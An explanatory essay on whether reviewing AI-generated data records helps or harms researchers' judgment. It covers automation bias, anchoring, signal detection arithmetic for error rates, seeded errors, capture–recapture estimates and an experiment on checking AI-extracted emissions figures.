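# Does reviewing AI-generated data records improve or degrade a researcher's judgment?

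## What reviewing an AI-generated record involves, and two meanings of good judgment

Researchers in many fields now use AI models to produce data. A model might extract a figure from a report, label a text, write a test question and its answer, or invent a simulated case, such as a fictional patient with a set of symptoms. Each such unit of data is a *record*. Models make mistakes, so researchers often have a person look at each record together with the model's answer and accept, change or reject it. This step is called *review*, and the answer shown to the reviewer is the *suggestion*. People who build training data for machine learning call this arrangement pre-annotation. The reviewer sees an answer before she sees the evidence for it, often hundreds of times in a row. Psychologists studied this situation long before language models existed, mostly in control rooms and cockpits.

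Take a researcher who needs the yearly carbon dioxide emissions of 1,000 companies. The figures sit in tables in the companies' reports, and the tables differ in layout from one company to the next. She has a model extract one value per report and then checks all 1,000 values against their sources. (The task is a realistic one: Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, built an experiment with 2,784 participants around it.)

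A single check has four steps. The researcher reads the suggestion, say 41,200 tonnes for 2023. She looks for the evidence by opening the report, finding the table and working out which cell matters. The table may have separate rows for direct emissions and for purchased electricity, a column for each year, and a heading that gives the unit as thousands of tonnes. She compares the number in that cell with the suggestion. Then she decides whether to accept it. The finished dataset records only her decision, so if she skips the two middle steps and clicks "accept", it looks exactly as it would if she had done them.

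The suggestion is either right or wrong, and she either lets it stand or does not, so a check can end in four ways:

| | She accepts it | She changes or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The suggestion is right** | Correct acceptance | Overcorrection |
| **The suggestion is wrong** | Undercorrection | Caught error |

A researcher may catch an error and still fail to correct it. For example, she may notice that the model took the value for the wrong year and then type in a value from the wrong row.

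Suppose 80 of the 1,000 values are wrong before she starts, a *base error rate* of 8%. If she flags 60 of those 80, her *catch rate* is 75%. If she also flags 23 of the 920 values that were right, her *false-alarm rate* is 2.5%. The *residual error rate* is the share of values still wrong after her review, and it depends on all three rates and on how well she repairs what she flags. Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging every value, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none.

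Computing any of these rates requires knowing which records are wrong. Researchers determine this by comparing the records with a *gold standard*, the set of answers they treat as correct. For an emissions value, the gold standard is the number in the right cell of the table, and two careful readers will nearly always agree on it. For a label such as "this post is hateful", it is usually a specialist's verdict or the majority vote of several people. Those people should use *independent judgment*, meaning they decide without seeing the model's suggestion. Otherwise, the model's mistakes can end up in the gold standard.

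Where no gold standard exists, researchers often report *agreement* instead, which is how often reviewers give the same answer. The figure may be raw or corrected for matches expected from guessing alone. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when all the reviewers saw the same suggestions. For example, five reviewers who all accept the same wrong value would have perfect agreement.

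### Judgment during review and judgment afterwards

Asking whether review is good for a researcher's judgment can mean asking how accurate her verdicts are while the suggestions are on the screen, or how well she judges on her own afterwards. *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* (Salomon, 1990) drew the same distinction for computers in general. Effects *with* a computer are changes in performance while a person works in partnership with it. Effects *of* a computer are the "cognitive residues" that the partnership leaves behind. In review, such a residue is an *after-effect*, a change in unaided judgment that remains once the suggestions are gone.

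The answers can differ because the AI's suggestion itself gives the reviewer information. If a model is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every suggestion without checking is also right 98% of the time. That accuracy doesn't show how well she would judge records alone, and she gets no practice at judging them.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the operators of automated industrial plants, explains why that lack of practice should matter. Skills decay without use, so an expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be an expert. People also recall knowledge more efficiently when they use it often, and they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. A reviewer gets plenty of practice at comparing but little at extracting or labelling from scratch, and usually nobody tells her which of her verdicts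 were wrong. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. A research group whose reviewers all learned to code texts before AI models were available may be in a similar position.

A lasting bad effect is not certain. Salomon described two ways that working with a computer could leave a person better off afterwards. The work may stretch a skill, or the person may internalize a procedure they first carried out with the computer's help. A novice who reviews a few hundred well-labelled texts could plausibly learn the categories from them, much as a student learns from worked examples. An expert with ten years of practice may miss many errors on a tiring afternoon without losing any skill.

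Lasting effects are also harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is difficult to tell whether a change in how people decide is a short-term adjustment to a new tool or a persistent shift. For example, someone who labels carelessly on the first morning without AI suggestions may only need that morning to get back into the habit of labeling without them.

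In experiments, researchers control who sees which suggestions and score the verdicts against a gold standard. This can show what effects the suggestions have, though usually on short tasks. Some experiments then remove the suggestions and test for an after-effect. Field comparisons and surveys cover real work, but with much weaker control over who reviews what. Audits re-check a *validated synthetic dataset*, a set of model-generated records that its makers released as checked by people. Audits can count the errors that remain but cannot establish why the reviewers missed them.

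### Monitoring and automation bias

Bainbridge's better-known argument is about checking. A designer automates a process because the human operator seems unreliable, then leaves the same operator to watch the automation and step in when it fails. But experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that is there because it decides better than the operator, since the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept.

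The half-hour limit does not transfer directly to reviewing records, because a plant operator waits for something to happen, while a reviewer has to act on every record and can keep the source open for as long as she likes. But a reviewer who encounters one wrong value in every two hundred is close to the position of an operator watching a dial that rarely moves. The remark about logs applies almost unchanged, because clicking "accept" 1,000 times is a kind of log-keeping. The impossible task recurs whenever a researcher uses a model because it labels better than the available people.

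Thorough checking can also worsen performance by adding to the reviewer's workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer support because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep the people monitoring it alert, because they would then stop trusting it. A similar problem could arise with *seeded errors*, which are known errors that a researcher plants among the records to estimate reviewers' catch rate from the share they flag. A few seeded errors in a thousand records are probably harmless, but planting many may change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure.

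In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, named the monitoring problem *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated answer replace one's own search for evidence. They had noticed that cockpit automation, which was meant to reduce human error, also created new kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced these errors to people using the automation's signals as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement" for gathering and weighing the information themselves. The bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from another source.

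*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this programme, describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others.

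Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without a prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18. On the six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. They gained this lead on the 88 events where the aid worked, with 83 correct responses against 72. On the other twelve events, by subtraction, they got fewer than six right, while students without the aid got nearly twelve right.

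So an aid can raise average accuracy but seriously reduce it on the cases where the aid is wrong. This matters for a dataset because the errors that survive review will tend to be the model's own, and a model's errors often share a cause. Beck and colleagues cite 2010 work by Fort and Sagot in which errors were more systematic after pre-annotation than in purely human annotation.

In the questionnaire at the end, the students put the aid's reliability at about 81% on average, when it was in fact 94%. They underestimated its reliability and still followed it when it was wrong, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their mistakes very well.

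Skitka set out two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and discount it in favour of the automated source. In the emissions example, the reviewer would either not open the table, or open it, see a different number and conclude that she must have the wrong row. Forcing reviewers to open the source helps only with the failure to look, so the two problems would need different remedies.

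Omission errors also have a counterpart in data work, and most researchers' review process hardly addresses it. If the model overlooks a company's restated figure in an appendix, or extracts nothing from a report, the reviewer has no suggestion to check. The catch rate covers only existing records, so it doesn't count these omissions.

Professional pilots made these errors as well. In simulated flights run by Mosier and colleagues, making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis and may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared. A reviewer's sincere statement that she checked every record is therefore weaker evidence that she did so than it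 sounds.

### Algorithm aversion and anchoring

People also make the opposite mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict real outcomes, such as how well MBA students had done on their course, with a statistical model available that predicted better than they did. Some participants first saw a series of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own (or, in one of the five studies, another participant's). Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

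A researcher with *algorithm aversion* would overcorrect during review, for example by "fixing" good values after finding three bad ones in the first twenty. The analogy is loose, though, because Dietvorst's participants made one choice that covered all future forecasts, and they had no source table to check a forecast against. A reviewer can distrust the model in general and still see that a particular number matches the source.

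*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes the two tendencies with the older terms *misuse* (relying on automation too much) and *disuse* (relying on it too little). The same people can show signs of both wariness and inattention. In the paper's hiring experiment, participants with a biased algorithm changed more of its scores, yet about 60% of them did not notice the bias.

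When a reviewer's overall trust changes, her catch rate and false-alarm rate tend to move together. If she becomes more suspicious, she flags more errors but also more correct values. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, she has to get more information from the evidence, which takes time or skill.

*Anchoring* is a different mechanism, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion of machines. It occurs when a value seen first pulls a later estimate or choice towards it, an idea that Beck and colleagues trace to a 1974 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Suppose a reviewer would have given an essay 4 out of 10. She sees a suggestion of 7, thinks it far too generous, and enters 5. By the count in the table above she has caught an error, but the suggestion has still moved her answer. When the answer is an exact figure, she can't settle on a value in between, but the suggestion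 can still steer her search. If it is 41,200, she may scan the source table for that number and stop when she finds it, without noticing that it is in the column for 2022.

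## The arithmetic of imperfect review

A reviewer who misses some errors and spoils some correct values can leave a dataset better or worse than she found it. The outcome depends on her catch rate and false-alarm rate, how many records were wrong before she started, and what she does with the ones she flags. Quality engineers had the same problem in factories, where inspectors pass some bad parts and reject some good ones. In 1975 Case, Bennett and Schmidt published formulas for the average quality of goods after such an inspection, under nine policies. People who review data mostly use two of these policies, either deleting the records they flag or changing them.

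### Deleting flagged records and changing them

Let the base error rate be *e*, the catch rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*. The share of records that are wrong and flagged is *es*, wrong but accepted is *e*(1 − *s*), right but flagged is (1 − *e*)*f*, and right and accepted is (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*).

If the reviewer deletes what she flags, only the accepted records remain, and the residual error rate is the share of wrong ones among them:

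residual error (deleting) = *e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

This is lower than *e* whenever *s* is greater than *f*. Deleting flagged records therefore lowers the error rate even if the reviewer is only slightly more likely to flag a wrong record than a right one. But it also shrinks the dataset, and the lost records may not be a random sample. If she tends to flag values from complicated tables, the finished dataset will contain too few companies with such tables.

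If she changes what she flags, no records disappear, but her false alarms now do damage. Suppose she fixes every error she catches and spoils every correct record she flags. The errors left are the ones she missed plus the ones she created:

residual error (changing) = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

That assumption is exactly true for a label with only two options, such as hateful or not hateful, because every change either corrects an error or introduces one.

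Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct records, and give her 1,000 records from a weaker model and 1,000 from a better one:

| | 10% wrong before review | 4% wrong before review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 16 |
| Correct records flagged | 45 | 48 |
| Error rate if she deletes flagged records | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Error rate if she changes flagged records | 8.5% | 6.4% |

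Changing the flagged records lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.5% with the weaker model, but the same work by the same person raises it from 4% to 6.4% with the better model.

Changing records helps only if she fixes more than she spoils, that is, if *es* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Setting the two equal and solving for *e* gives the break-even base error rate:

break-even *e* = *f* / (*s* + *f*)

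For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%. If fewer than 7.7% of the records are wrong when she starts, her review adds more errors than it removes.

The false-alarm rate matters so much because correct records usually far outnumber wrong ones. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition for language models that revise earlier answers. Applied to review, it requires the catch rate to exceed the false-alarm rate multiplied by (1 − *e*)/*e*. That multiplier is 3 when a quarter of the records are wrong and 19 when 5% are. At 4% it is 24, so a reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a catch rate of 120%, which means she would do more harm than good even if she caught every error.

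Something like this happened in an experiment on lie detection. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes participants who saw a model's predictions before making their own judgments. Following the model on every case would have given them 89% accuracy, but they reached only 76%. Their error rate was therefore 24%, compared with the model's 11%. By the formula for changed records, they must have overturned at least 15% of the model's correct judgments (if they caught none of its mistakes) and at most 27% (if they caught them all).

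Those limits are wide because comparing accuracy before and after review gives only the difference between the number of errors fixed and the number made. Reitich shows the same problem in a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have changed as few as 8 right answers to wrong ones, or as many as 17. A researcher can count the errors fixed and the errors made only if she keeps the original suggestion next to each reviewer's decision and has a gold standard for a sample.

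### Imperfect repairs and harmless false alarms

With numbers, unlike two-option labels, a flag doesn't settle what happens to the record. The reviewer may catch an error and type in another wrong value. She may also flag a correct value, go back to the table, and end up typing the same number again. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula that covers both cases. If *r* is the chance that she repairs an error she has caught, and *b* is the chance that a false alarm really breaks a correct record, then

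residual error = *e*(1 − *sr*) + (1 − *e*)*fb*

Suppose the reviewer repairs nine in ten of the errors she catches and restores the original number after four in five of her false alarms. At a base error rate of 4%, she now leaves 2.8% of the records wrong, down from 6.4%. Her break-even point drops from 7.7% to 1.8%. So requiring a fresh reading of the source for every flagged value may improve the dataset more than raising the catch rate would.

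Polat and colleagues derived the formula for software that checks language models' chemical claims against databases. For claims about molecular formulas, it predicted a residual error of 4.5%, and they observed 4%. The software repaired between 80% and 97% of the errors it caught, depending on the kind of claim, but it caught between 19% and 94% of errors, so most of the variation in its usefulness came from detection. This pattern may not hold for human reviewers, because the software can take the right answer from the database when it flags an error, while a person who notices that a figure looks wrong still has to find the right one.

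When a model makes no errors, a reviewer's changes can only make the data worse, however good her repairs are elsewhere. A laboratory might write its review procedure when the model gets 10% of values wrong, find that it helps, and keep it through two model upgrades. If review then began to do more harm than good, the laboratory wouldn't be able to tell from its logs. In the example with the simple formula, the reviewer flags 105 of 1,000 records under the old model and 72 under the new one, a drop the laboratory would expect if the data had improved and review still worked. But 48 of those 72 changes are mistakes, whereas most of her changes under the old model were improvements.

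This prediction assumes that the reviewer changes records rather than deleting them, and that a fair share of her false alarms damage correct records. It also assumes that her catch rate and false-alarm rate stay roughly the same as errors become rarer. This last assumption is more doubtful, and examining it requires distinguishing a reviewer who has become less willing to flag records from one who has become worse at telling correct records from incorrect ones.

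### Discrimination and the decision threshold

*Signal detection theory* separates the two. It assumes that each record looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree, and that these levels of suspicion form a bell curve for correct records and another of the same width, centred higher, for wrong ones. The curves overlap because some correct values look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer picks a level of suspicion and flags every record above it.

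Two numbers describe her. *Sensitivity*, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well she can tell wrong records from right ones. The *decision threshold*, or criterion, written *c*, is how far her cut-off lies above the midpoint between the centres. A positive *c* means that she leans towards accepting. Both follow from the rates already defined:

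*d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*s*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer in the example, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64. Her *d′* is therefore 1.90 and her *c* is 0.70.

For any base error rate, some threshold leaves the fewest errors in total. Under the assumptions above it lies at ln[(1 − *e*)/*e*] / *d′*, which for her is 1.67 when 4% of the records are wrong. The table compares her with three others, all of whom fix the wrong records they flag and spoil the correct ones:

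| Reviewer | *d′* | *c* | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors left (4% before review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 1.90 | 0.70 | 60% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Same discrimination, best threshold | 1.90 | 1.67 | 23% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Poorer discrimination, original threshold | 1.00 | 0.70 | 42% | 12% | 13.4% |
| Poorer discrimination, best threshold | 1.00 | 3.18 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 4.0% |

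The reviewer in the example sees enough in the evidence to improve the dataset, but her threshold is too low: she acts on suspicions that are too weak given how rare errors are. An instruction such as "change a value only if you can point to the cell that holds the right one" might fix that. No instruction about when to flag will do much for the reviewer with a *d′* of 1.00. Her best option is to accept practically everything, which leaves the error rate about where it was. To improve the dataset, she needs better evidence, more time or more training.

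(The "best" threshold here treats a missed error and a spoiled record as equally bad. If a missed error is worse, for instance because the model's errors all lean the same way, she should flag more readily than the table suggests.)

When the sample contains few errors, a reviewer will often catch all or none of them, which makes *z* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, recommends adding one half to the number caught and one to the number of errors. A reviewer who catches five out of five errors then has a catch rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

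### How reviewers change as errors become rarer

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it becomes rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

Most of this seems to be a change of threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, observers became much less willing to report one, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The average shift in willingness was 1.8 standard deviations, though the true average may be lower because smaller studies reported bigger shifts. A reviewer who grows more reluctant to flag records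 as the model improves will miss a larger share of the errors, but she will also spoil fewer correct records, and her break-even point will fall. Her reluctance may therefore be close to the right response, even if it looks like growing carelessness.

It is uncertain whether the same shift happens in record review. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and data reviewers rarely get that feedback. They also describe sorting experiments without feedback in which people did the opposite and applied a category to more cases as it became rarer. As errors became rarer, a reviewer who did this would start to see errors in records she used to accept.

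Reviewers' effort can also change. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs each further minute of checking against the chance of finding an error. In the model, a worker who knows the true error rate checks less as the AI improves, and the share of work with an uncaught error stays constant until checking is no longer worthwhile. With Lijo's example figures (five minutes on average to find an error, ten hours of trouble if it is missed), that share is about 0.85%. The implied catch rate is 92% when a tenth of the drafts are wrong, 79% when 4% are, and 15% when 1% are. This is a good reason not to assume that a catch rate measured on last year's AI still holds. The model contains no false alarms, so it can't show review doing harm. Lijo tested it only on AI reviewers. One that was given an error rate ten times too low checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each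 brief, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

Discrimination itself may get worse as a system improves, because the errors it still makes can be harder to detect. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces without the verdicts of commercial face-recognition software. Most pairs showed different people whom the software had scored as matches. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that passed only under the software's laxer settings, and 21% of those that passed under much stricter settings. Their *d′* fell from 1.81 to 1.24. If the same happens with extracted values, the break-even point rises as the base error rate falls. If the reviewer in the example caught only 40% of the harder errors, with no change in false alarms, the base error rate would have to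 be above 11% for her review to help.

### Why shared suggestions raise agreement

Agreement, the usual substitute for a gold standard, can rise when reviewers share suggestions even if their accuracy doesn't.

Suppose two reviewers choose between two labels for each post and have no idea which is right, so they agree 50% of the time by chance. Now suppose both see the model's suggestion, and each independently adopts it 60% of the time and guesses otherwise. Both adopt it on 36% of the posts, where they always agree. They still agree on half of the other 64%, which adds 32 percentage points and raises their total agreement from 50% to 68%.

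The 68% agreement rate doesn't depend on whether the model's suggestions are right. Each reviewer's accuracy stays at 50% if the model is right half the time, and falls to 38% if it is right only 30% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, doesn't help either. Kappa is 0 when reviewers match only as often as guessing would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here it rises from 0 to 0.36, as long as the model suggests both options equally often, because it removes the matches expected from guessing but not the extra matches that come from reviewers following the same suggestions.

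For the same reason, adding reviewers may not remove the model's errors. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time without suggestions, their majority would be wrong on 2.8% of posts. If each adopts the model's suggestion 60% of the time, then when the suggestion is wrong, each reviewer is wrong 64% of the time, and the majority is wrong 70% of the time because a majority vote amplifies the more likely answer.

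Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) saw this with a different shared influence in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They analysed students' classifications of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. In the group for whom only 10% of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous images, and the majority's miss rate rose as more students voted. The students had all adapted to the same rarity, with no AI suggestion involved.

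### Estimating missed errors from seeded errors

A researcher can estimate the catch rate without a gold standard for the whole dataset by seeding it with known errors. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 records are wrong, but the researcher doesn't know that number. She plants 20 more records with known errors, and the reviewer flags 12 of them, a catch rate of about 60%. The reviewer also flags 72 of the real records, and the researcher checks these closely and confirms that 24 are wrong. If 24 is 60% of the total, there were about 40 errors, and about 16 are still in the dataset.

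The examination of the flags is essential. Dividing all 72 by 0.6 would give an estimate of 120 errors, three times too many. If checking each flag is too expensive, she can also mix in records that she knows to be right, use them to estimate the false-alarm rate, and solve for the base error rate:

*e* = (share of records flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example this is (0.072 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 4%.

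Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%. The number of missed errors could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 38, even before allowing for chance variation in the 24 real errors caught. A reviewer who catches all 20 seeded errors could still be missing up to 14% of errors.

The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real errors. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of suggestions with a mistyped number but only 31% of those that broke a definition. A researcher who plants typos to test reviewers of a model that confuses definitions will overestimate how many of the model's errors they catch.

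Planting errors can change the catch rate as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students got better at finding the T in 250 ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and were followed by feedback. When there were two possible targets, the students improved mainly at finding the one that was planted more often. Epping and colleagues found a similar effect on a commercial labelling platform, which mixes in images with known answers to score its workers. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among those images from 20% to 50%, but kept it at 20% among the unlabelled images, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms.

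A catch rate measured with many seeded errors therefore applies to review with many seeded errors. The rate may drop if the researcher stops seeding errors once the reviewer has passed the test. For the same reason, a researcher who wants a more alert reviewer might keep seeding them.

### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same records can stand in for the seeds. If the first catches 24 errors and the second catches 14 of those same 24, the second reviewer's catch rate is about 14/24, or 58%. If she caught 24 errors in all, the total is roughly 24 / 0.58, or 41. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors caught by each reviewer and *m* caught by both,

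estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

This method is called *capture–recapture*. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and note that it applies to any search by two or more people. A common variant, the Chapman estimate, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which still gives an answer when the reviewers find no errors in common. Here it also gives a total of about 41 errors. The two reviewers found 34 different errors between them, so about 7 remain.

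False alarms do even more damage here than with seeds. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost" animal that never turns up again. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, ghosts add to the counts but not to the overlap, so the estimate is too high. If each reviewer in the example flags 72 records and the researcher treats every flag as an error, the overlap is only about 17 and the estimate is around 300 errors, although there are only 40.

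The formula also assumes that the reviewers catch errors independently, so an error caught by the first is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. Showing both reviewers the same suggestions undermines this assumption. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong suggestions look convincing, and each reviewer catches 30% of them, while the other 20 look odd, and each reviewer catches 90%. Each reviewer still catches 24 errors, but 18 of these are now caught by both. The formula therefore estimates 24 × 24 / 18, or 32, errors in total. The reviewers found 30 different errors between them, so 2 appear to remain. In fact 10 remain, and most of them are convincing ones.

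Reviewers would tend to miss the same errors to some extent even without suggestions, because some tables are harder than others for everyone. A shared suggestion adds to this overlap by pulling both reviewers towards the same wrong answer. In the extreme case they miss exactly the same errors, and the formula gives an estimate of zero missed errors.

Two reviewers' lists can't reveal the problem, because a large overlap may mean that both are thorough or that both were misled in the same way. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts that use this method, says that testing for dependence always requires at least one more source, and recommends using three or more sources. A third reviewer who sees the same suggestions would help little, so the extra source should be someone who extracts the values from scratch.

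Another option is to treat dependent sources as one. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes a count of unreported deaths that used two official sources, which turned out to be highly interdependent. The researchers merged them into one list and compared it with church records. A research group could likewise pool the errors found by everyone who saw the suggestions and compare them with the errors found by a person who did not.

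## Experiments on records with a known right answer

To apply the formulas, a researcher needs real catch rates and false-alarm rates. These are easiest to measure on records with one right answer, such as a number in a table.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues planted errors in the emissions task. They recruited 2,784 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that offers short paid tasks, and showed each one ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a value attributed to "the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The rules were at the bottom of every screen. For example, a correct value had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes rather than a percentage.

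The researchers wrote these values by hand, instead of having an AI generate them, to control where the errors fell. They copied four kinds of mistake that language models had made on such tables: values from the wrong year, values from the wrong category of emissions, wrong digits, and values that broke one of the rules.

The first three tables were meant to shape participants' impression of the suggestions. Half of the participants saw three correct suggestions and half saw three wrong ones. Everyone then checked the same seven suggestions, four wrong and three right, and the researchers scored only these. The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Separately, a random half could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee by finishing among the most accurate 10%.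 The three treatments combined to make eight groups.

Participants caught 82% of the values with wrong digits, about 77% of those from the wrong cell, and 31% of those that broke a rule. This order makes sense because each type of error is harder to check for than the one before. A number with wrong digits appears nowhere in the table, so anyone who looks for it will notice. A number from the wrong cell does appear there, so the reviewer also has to check the row and column headings. To catch a value that breaks a rule, the reviewer has to understand why a number in the table still doesn't count.

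The same lack of knowledge can also lead people to reject correct suggestions. To recognize that one suggestion from a BlackBerry report was correct, participants had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted it. However, there were so few tables that one or two awkward reports may have strongly affected the results for the harder cases.

Overall, participants judged about 67% of the seven suggestions correctly. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57%. If the four wrong suggestions were one of each kind, participants caught about two-thirds of them on average and must also have rejected about a third of the right ones. The break-even base error rate would then be about 33%, meaning that review by these people would make a dataset worse unless at least a third of it was wrong to begin with. This estimate is pessimistic because the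 BlackBerry table alone would account for most of the mistaken rejections, but a real dataset will also contain some tables that most reviewers misread.

Beck and colleagues also point out that if errors survive mainly in confusing tables, review may favour companies that report their emissions unclearly or incompletely.

### Effort, incentives and attitudes

Beck and colleagues found that people who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, a result they emphasize in the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who didn't have to type, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

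The extra effort seems to have made reviewers less willing to reject records (a higher decision threshold, in signal detection terms) without much changing their ability to tell right from wrong. At a base error rate of 4%, lowering the false-alarm rate by one point prevents as many mistakes as raising the catch rate by 24 points. A typing requirement that makes reviewers a little reluctant to reject could therefore improve the dataset, even though it lets more of the model's errors through.

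The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small, and participants may have doubted that they could reach the top 10%. They may also have already been trying as hard as they could, and the tables may have been difficult because they required knowledge of accounting rules, which a larger bonus would not provide.

The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference either. Beck and colleagues don't describe showing participants the correct answers, so a participant who missed the first three errors had no reason to become suspicious. Dietvorst and colleagues did find that people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err, but their participants saw the true results next to the forecasts.

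Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the sample, performed much like those with favourable views.

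This result doesn't show that sceptics are better reviewers for every dataset. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so anyone inclined to reject suggestions had an advantage. If only 4% had been wrong, the same inclination could have lowered accuracy. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed. Still, Beck and colleagues' warning about their own profession is reasonable. AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and they may overlook errors when they evaluate automated systems.

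The time participants spent on each suggestion would not have helped a supervisor find the missed errors. They averaged 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones, and the average was the same whether they answered correctly or not. In the adjusted analysis, people who spent longer on the whole task missed somewhat fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

### Checking data compared with entering it again

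Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the values without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether people would have done better from scratch. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), an older experiment on data entry, comes closer to that comparison. It had 195 undergraduates copy 30 paper data sheets into a computer, each randomly assigned to one of three methods. One group typed everything once. Another did the same and then compared the entries with the paper by eye. The third typed everything twice and corrected the entries where the two versions differed.

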